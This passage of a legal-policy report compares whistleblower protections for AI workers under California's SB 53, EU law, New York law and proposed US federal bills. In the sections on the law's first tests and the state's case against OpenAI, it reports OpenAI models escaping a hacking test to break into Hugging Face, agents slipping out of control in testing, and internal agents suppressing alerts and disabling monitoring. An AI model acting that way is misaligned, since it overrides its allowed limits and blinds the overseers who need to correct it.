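If a covered employee sues over retaliation, the burden of proof shifts as it does in other California whistleblower cases. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her, the company has to prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

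An employee who sues over retaliation can ask for an injunction while the case continues, which could stop a dismissal or other punishment. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law. The judge must consider whether the retaliation will deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. This may be the most useful remedy in the act, because a lawsuit can last for years and a locked-out researcher's knowledge soon goes out of date. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct, so the two sides may just start arguing about its reasons earlier.

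If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. Lawyers disagree about whether she can also get damages. The legal site Regulatory Oversight (2025) says employees can get only injunctions and legal fees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's guide for employers, says employees can also claim damages for any harm they suffer.

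The law firm is probably right, because the act's remedies add to those in other California laws. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that California already lets employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. But she criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay or damages, and for letting companies require arbitration. A dismissed employee might have to spend a lot of money to establish what they can claim.

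The fines for retaliation are much smaller than those for breaking the framework:

| Violation | Maximum fine | Who can pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation against a whistleblower | $10,000 per violation | The state's Labor Commissioner |
| A large developer breaking its framework, making a banned false statement or failing to report an incident | $1 million per violation | The Attorney General only |

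A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. LawAI is surely right that a fine of that size won't deter anyone, but a lawsuit from a researcher who has lost millions of dollars in unvested shares might.

### One skipped test, three reporters

Suppose a large developer in California promises in its SB 53 framework to finish a full bioweapons test before each release. It launches a model with the test half done, and its release report describes the test as complete. Three people know this is false. A risk assessor was running the test, a product engineer saw it marked unfinished on the launch checklist, and a contractor was writing test questions when a manager told her to stop.

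| | Risk assessor | Product engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can report the skipped test and false statement | Yes | Yes | Not clearly protected |
| Can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Yes | Probably not | Not clearly protected |
| Protected recipients for a violation | Government agencies, her superiors, colleagues who can investigate | The same | Perhaps a government agency, if a vendor employs her |
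| Guaranteed an anonymous internal channel | Yes | Unclear | No |

**The risk assessor** is almost certainly a covered employee, so both sections of the Labor Code protect her. She can report directly to the Attorney General or tell her manager first. She doesn't have to prove that the model could help make a weapon, because the skipped test and the false report are violations in themselves.

**The product engineer** has nearly the same protection for this report. Section 1102.5 applies to all employees, even those whose work doesn't involve safety. He can tell a government agency, his manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. LawAI argues that the law should also protect him if he reports a violation through the anonymous channel, since the people who run it have that authority. But the company only has to open the channel to covered employees, so he may not have access.

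**The contractor** may know as much as the assessor, but she is in a much worse position because neither section clearly protects her from the AI company. If she has worked there full time for years, she could argue that she is legally an employee. LawAI thinks this argument might succeed, and Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their suppliers' practices because California defines employment broadly.

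Section 1102.5 may stop a staffing firm from punishing a worker it has placed at an AI company for reporting that company to a government agency. The wording Kodama and Chen quote covers disclosures of a violation of the law and doesn't require that the worker's own employer committed it. This wouldn't help her much if the AI company asked the firm to send someone else.

The result changes if the company never promised to finish the test and made no false statement about it. Suppose the partial results suggest the model could give expert-level help in making a weapon. The risk assessor can report this as a catastrophic danger. The product engineer can draw the same conclusion from the results, but he would have to persuade a court that he is a covered employee. He would be safer if he could find a violation to report.

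To be legally protected from retaliation, the assessor also needs "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a danger or a violation, whereas she only needs to believe it in good faith to use the company's anonymous channel. LawAI warns that if she honestly passes on a rumour and the company finds out who she is, she may have used the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1. Anthropic avoids some of this problem by defining good faith in its policy as a reasonable belief.

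The legislature could have avoided it too, by protecting anyone who uses the channel as the law intends. Until it adds that protection, an employee should write down what she saw and why it worried her before she reports it. The assessor with an unfinished test log has reasonable cause even if another team turns out to have completed the test.

### Why the law is so narrow

Many of the gaps came from compromises. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, and the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show the change from "employee" to "covered employee".

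| Subject | Earlier version of the bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Protected as whistleblowers | Not included |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Independent audits of compliance | Yearly from 2030 | None |

The headline of Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, goes too far for employees who report that a company has broken its framework, since they have real protection that they lacked in 2025. "Illusion" is a fairer description of the contractor's position.

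Outside evaluators also lost protection at the last minute, according to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. A developer can still use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from reporting a danger to a regulator. Ganz and Koch also object that the law puts too much of the burden of disclosing dangers on staff. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but if someone discovers a new danger later, the company doesn't have to announce the details before harm occurs, so an employee may have to risk her career to disclose them.

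The loss of the audits makes this burden heavier, because an auditor would have checked each year whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework. Without that check, the Attorney General will often depend on an employee to point out a breach.

A serious argument for a modest law is that the realistic alternative may have been no law at all. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said he worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom "would sign". Two industry groups opposed even the narrower bill, which Anthropic supported, and three more wanted further changes.

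*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be useless, but that waiting for certainty before regulating could leave the public exposed. It therefore favours letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws.

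This is a good argument against telling companies exactly which tests to run. It doesn't justify leaving out contractors, because a company can protect a contractor from retaliation without changing any of its technical practices. Excluding contractors also makes little sense if the government is supposed to verify companies' claims, because contractors could tell the government when a claim is false.

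The threshold of more than 50 casualties is easier to defend, because it limits special protection to the dangers the act was written to address, and LawAI acknowledges that reports from risk specialists are likely to be better informed. But a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw can rarely estimate how many people it might kill. Luskin notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial wrongdoing, protects whistleblowers from retaliation without a monetary threshold. SB 53's casualty threshold doesn't apply, however, to someone reporting that a company has broken its framework, so her conclusion that the act is "all but unusable" for whistleblowers is too pessimistic.

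### Which companies the law covers

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A covered developer must publish and follow a framework only if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Revenue is often public, but companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. In late January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Three days later, Kodama and Chen named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of companies governed by the Californian and European rules. Both lists can be reasonable, because LawAI counted only companies publicly known to qualify.

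LawAI's count is probably out of date, because developers have trained much stronger models during 2026. An employee's protection may depend on whether their company is covered, but the act doesn't create a public register of covered companies. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027.

### The first tests of the law

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by breaking its own framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company rejected the allegation. According to a correction to the story, OpenAI said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework.

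If the framework's wording really was ambiguous, the company may have a good defence. But SB 53 would be easy to evade if a company could interpret every unclear clause in its own favour after a release. An employee could provide evidence of how staff understood the clause before the release, such as an old launch checklist that lists the disputed safeguard as mandatory.

Another weakness in the law is its narrow definition of a reportable incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, but KQED concluded that OpenAI didn't have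 to report this to the state.

KQED's further claim that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running is less certain. The exclusion applies when a model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Even without the exclusion, the state would have had to show that the models used deception to get around OpenAI's controls and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

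Section 1102.5 could still have protected an OpenAI employee who reported the break-in to the authorities, if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken its Preparedness Framework or a computer-crime law. The section covers reports of violations of any state or federal law.

The incident changed the debate about SB 53. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener had told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September, he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

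### The state's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't appear to rely on SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. Neither that article nor Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions SB 53.

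The state has good reasons to use the older laws. They don't require a catastrophic risk, and they let the state ask a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework. But the older laws' fines are much lower, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which can include violations of other laws, so the state might be able to add SB 53 violations to its case later.

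Some of the allegations are close to what SB 53 prohibits. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The public disclosure could be misleading if OpenAI implied that the list was complete, though leaving incidents out isn't necessarily a false statement. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this through deception and materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it to the state. The public might not know whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports are confidential.

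OpenAI told Boone that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### What the state can do with a report

An employee who contacts Attorney General Bonta's office needs someone there who can understand the evidence. Ganz and Koch wrote that the office had announced plans to hire an AI expert. According to The Criterion AI, a minor website, Reuters reported in February 2026 that Bonta was building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". The Office of Emergency Services has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report.

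LawAI points out that if a risk assessor reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the company change course. The law would protect the assessor for reporting the danger, but possibly nobody could act on her report.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports he has reviewed from covered employees. The summary should give the first official indication of whether AI staff use the law. But it has to cover only reports made under the new section, so it may leave out a product engineer's report under section 1102.5 that a company violated its framework.

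## Protection in Europe, New York and proposed US federal law

California's law does not protect most contractors or anyone who takes a concern to the press. European Union law protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

### The Whistleblower Directive

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and member states have since written it into their national laws. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Until then, people who reported a breach of the Act had to rely mostly on staying anonymous, although the Directive may already have covered some AI cases involving product safety or data privacy,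 as BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations* notes.

The Directive protects current and former employees, job applicants, trainees, shareholders, managers, self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects anyone at work who helps a reporter in confidence, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. The contractor whose manager told her to stop writing bioweapons test questions has no clear protection in California, but she would clearly be protected if she did the same job in Dublin, even if an outside vendor employed her.

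A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. She can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to hide one. If she shows in court that she reported and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had other, justified reasons. In California she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the harm, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the company's files.

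Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to tell the person who made it what they have done or plan to do. Three months is a long time if the company is about to release a model. SB 53 requires monthly updates, but only for covered employees. People in the EU can also report to a public authority without going to the company first. National authorities normally have three months to give feedback too, or six in justified cases.

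### Going public

The Directive protects someone who goes to the press or posts online in any of these situations:

- she reported to an authority, with or without trying the company first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadlines;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

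An engineer could argue that the danger is imminent if she learns that her company will release a model the next day with its bioweapon safeguards switched off, but not if she knows only that a risk report is two weeks late. Many cases will fall between these two, and someone who misjudges their case could lose their protection, so it is usually safer to report to an authority first.

The "Right to Warn" letter doesn't settle who decides that other channels have failed. The Directive partly solves this problem with its deadlines. If an authority hasn't replied after six months, the employee doesn't have to judge for herself whether that channel has failed. If it has replied, a court may still have to decide whether the reply amounted to appropriate action.

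### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use it. Users need a professional connection to the company they report, a condition many outside evaluators should meet. Members of the public with a complaint can use a separate tool, described in Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*.

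Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can use a secure inbox to follow their report's progress and answer questions without revealing who they are. The Commission promises a high standard of confidentiality, but its page on the tool gives no deadline for a reply.

An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's reporting tool if her company offers its models in Europe, but she should be careful about relying on European protection. The Directive works through the national laws of EU member states, and a court in Ireland or France probably could not get her job in California back. SB 53's section on catastrophic dangers also does not list the AI Office as a recipient of reports. She would be better protected if she reported to the California Attorney General.

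### Whether breaking a framework breaks EU law

In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework violates state law. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks from these models), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't include a general duty for companies to follow their own published frameworks.

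The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI links companies' safety frameworks to the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to write a framework, put it into practice and give it to the AI Office. A signatory that ignores its framework breaks the code and may then have to show in some other way that it is meeting its legal duties.

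Whether the law protects an employee who reports a broken promise depends on which promise the company broke. A company that skips a bioweapons test has probably breached its legal duty to evaluate the model, whatever its framework requires, but one that publishes a report late may have broken only a promise. The Directive helps employees in doubtful cases because its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without being strictly unlawful.

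One advantage of this approach over California's is that staff can report a breach even if the company never published a framework. For example, Mistral had no published framework in July 2026, but its staff in Paris can still report breaches of the AI Act.

The code also describes what a healthy attitude to risk looks like inside a company. Its examples include:

- telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance on the company's website;
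- using anonymous surveys to check that staff are comfortable raising concerns;
- acting on internal reports;
- not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks.

The list gives only examples, so a company can sign the code without doing everything on it. Google signed the code but keeps its detailed whistleblowing policy internal.

### New York's general law

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law wasn't written for AI, but it may be the best American whistleblower law for someone worried about a danger that breaks no rule. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception.

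Until New York amended its whistleblower law in 2021, private-sector employees had to show that their employer had broken the law in a way that created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Now they need only reasonably believe that there is either a violation or such a danger, the Central New York Business Journal reported. The law has no casualty threshold like the one in SB 53, so it can protect a researcher who thinks a model could help someone kill ten people. She also doesn't have to belong to a safety team.

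New York's law covers independent contractors and former employees. It also counts a threat to contact the immigration authorities as retaliation, according to Safety+Health's *New York expands whistleblower protections for private-sector employees*. This protection is useful in AI, where many researchers depend on a work visa.

People who suffer retaliation have two years to sue and can ask for a jury. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists front pay (compensation for future lost earnings), punitive damages and a $10,000 civil penalty among the remedies. The penalty is as small as California's, but punitive damages could be much larger.

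Section 740 generally requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body. There are exceptions, for instance if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't fix the problem. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous at work would need to qualify for an exception. The law doesn't protect reports to journalists, and it is unlikely to help an AI employee who works in California.

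### What the RAISE Act adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no whistleblower section and doesn't require companies to provide an anonymous channel or monthly updates. But it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and bans materially false statements about that compliance. A breach of a framework will therefore violate New York law from January, and section 740 should protect an employee who reports it. The Act leaves existing rights like this one intact.

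The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the disclosure statement the act requires. California has no such list, so New York employees will be able to check more easily whether the law applies to their company.

Any member of the public, including an employee, will be able to report a critical safety incident to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The definition of an incident is close to California's, so a skipped test doesn't count as one. The office must review incident reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public.

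### The federal gap and Senator Grassley's bill

No US federal law gives general protection to private-sector employees who report AI dangers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only by government employees. Laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that the law had to change.

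Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Under the text of the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a person could report any of three things if she reasonably believed that it had occurred:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
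- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

The part about security is useful because a company that protects its model weights poorly may not be breaking any law. An employee who warned her managers that a thief could copy the weights would be protected without having to predict how many people might die.

The bill covers employees and independent contractors, both current and former. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list.

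Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

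The bill allows years to bring a lawsuit, but a complaint to the Department of Labor has to follow the procedure in an existing aviation law, which gives people only 90 days to file. An employee who didn't know about the shorter deadline could lose her case by missing it.

A bigger weakness is that the bill would not clearly protect an employee who reported only that her company had broken its safety framework. The bill covers violations of federal law, but the duty to follow a framework comes from state law in California and New York. Her report would also need to involve a substantial danger, a security lapse or a federal violation. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of suggested amendments, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend that the bill also cover state laws on AI, although they concede that this would create some legal complications.

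They also want to delete the words about a failure to respond appropriately, which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They worry that an employee would have to prove both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief in both. But the wording also causes a problem for an employee who reports a danger on the day she discovers it. She may be telling the company for the first time, so it can't have failed to respond yet. Read literally, the bill might not protect her until she complained again.

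Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action on the bill after the day it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee.

### The defence bill and the House proposals

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that this route gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists it as amendment 6115, "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it waits until a senator calls it up. Senators filed more than 200 amendments to the bill that day, and most such amendments never get a vote.

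On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would turn the leading state rules against retaliation into national standards. Sayidali and colleagues consider it weaker than Grassley's bill, but think all these proposals get most of the basics right, including a reasonable-belief standard and protection for both internal and external reports.

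*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) could help employees most through its rules for companies. It would require large developers to comply with their published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Breaking a framework would then violate federal law, so an employee could also report it under Grassley's bill. The draft would also introduce independent audits, which California dropped from SB 53.

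In exchange, states would lose power over AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A single national rule would be simpler for companies and would protect staff outside California and New York. But Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The danger for employees is that Congress might replace protections that already work with weaker ones.

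ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers expected the GAAIA draft to fail. In July, its sponsors' ideas on audits and transparency reports reappeared in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

### Three gaps in the federal proposals

Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill, the defence amendment and the House draft, but identify three gaps in them.

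The first concerns confidentiality agreements. The proposals would stop a company from enforcing one against someone who has made a protected report, but they wouldn't stop the company from asking her to sign it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in March that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that. Under an SEC rule, imposing such an agreement is itself a violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 financial year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. The number of cases suggests that some companies still impose these agreements, but the rule lets the SEC act before anyone has to risk her job.

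The second gap is that the proposals protect only people a company pays. Outside researchers who test models are often not paid by the developer, and the developer can cut off their access if they find something embarrassing. Staff at an evaluation group could be in this position even when they work in an AI company's offices. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This limit seems sensible, since the company would have chosen to give these people access.

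The third gap is equity. It isn't clear whether a court would treat canceling an employee's shares as retaliation, or how it would value shares in a private company. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the law could settle whether canceling shares counts as retaliation.

Closing all three gaps wouldn't have fully protected Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity so that he could criticise the company in public. The federal proposals would protect reports to officials and managers, but not public criticism. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to public disclosures when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious, much as the EU does.

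### Arguments against wider protection

Companies' main objection is that employees might reveal trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* takes this seriously, but argues that Grassley's bill protects more people and more kinds of report than SB 53 while still respecting employers' legitimate interests. The bill protects those interests largely by limiting who can receive reports, since a regulator is unlikely to pass a model's design to a competitor. The limit is not very strict, though, because every member of Congress is on the list of recipients. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, speaking on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, said that at most the bill "doesn't go far enough".

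The trade-secret objection is much stronger against protecting public disclosures. Once an employee has published a security weakness, nobody can take it back, even if a court later decides that she misjudged the danger. The EU accepts some of this risk so that employees can go public when an authority fails to act.

Another objection is that Grassley's bill is too broad. Its definition of AI includes almost any system that learns from data, and it applies to employers in every industry. A hospital clerk who reported a faulty scheduling system might qualify for protection. If thousands of such complaints reached the Department of Labor, a researcher with evidence about a dangerous model could wait longer for a decision. Congress could reduce such delays without narrowing the bill by giving urgent safety cases priority.

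Some of the proposed additions could also be abused. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. An employee who expected to lose her job for poor work could make a report just to gain that protection. The company could still rebut the presumption with evidence of the poor work. EU employers already have to rebut a similar presumption, with no 90-day limit.

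### How the laws compare

The table leaves out the House proposals. The defence amendment would work in nearly the same way as S. 1792.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Staff, former staff, contractors, suppliers' workers and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely ones | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in some cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law; the employer must disprove retaliation |
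| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of state or federal law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, superiors or colleagues who can investigate | Damages, legal fees and a fine of up to $10,000 |
| California, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors or certain colleagues | Early injunction and legal fees; lawyers disagree about damages |
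| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor, then usually a public body | Reinstatement, back and front pay, punitive damages and a $10,000 penalty |
| S. 1792 (not law) | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Federal violations, poor responses to substantial dangers and security lapses | Federal officials, agencies, Congress, supervisors or certain colleagues | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |
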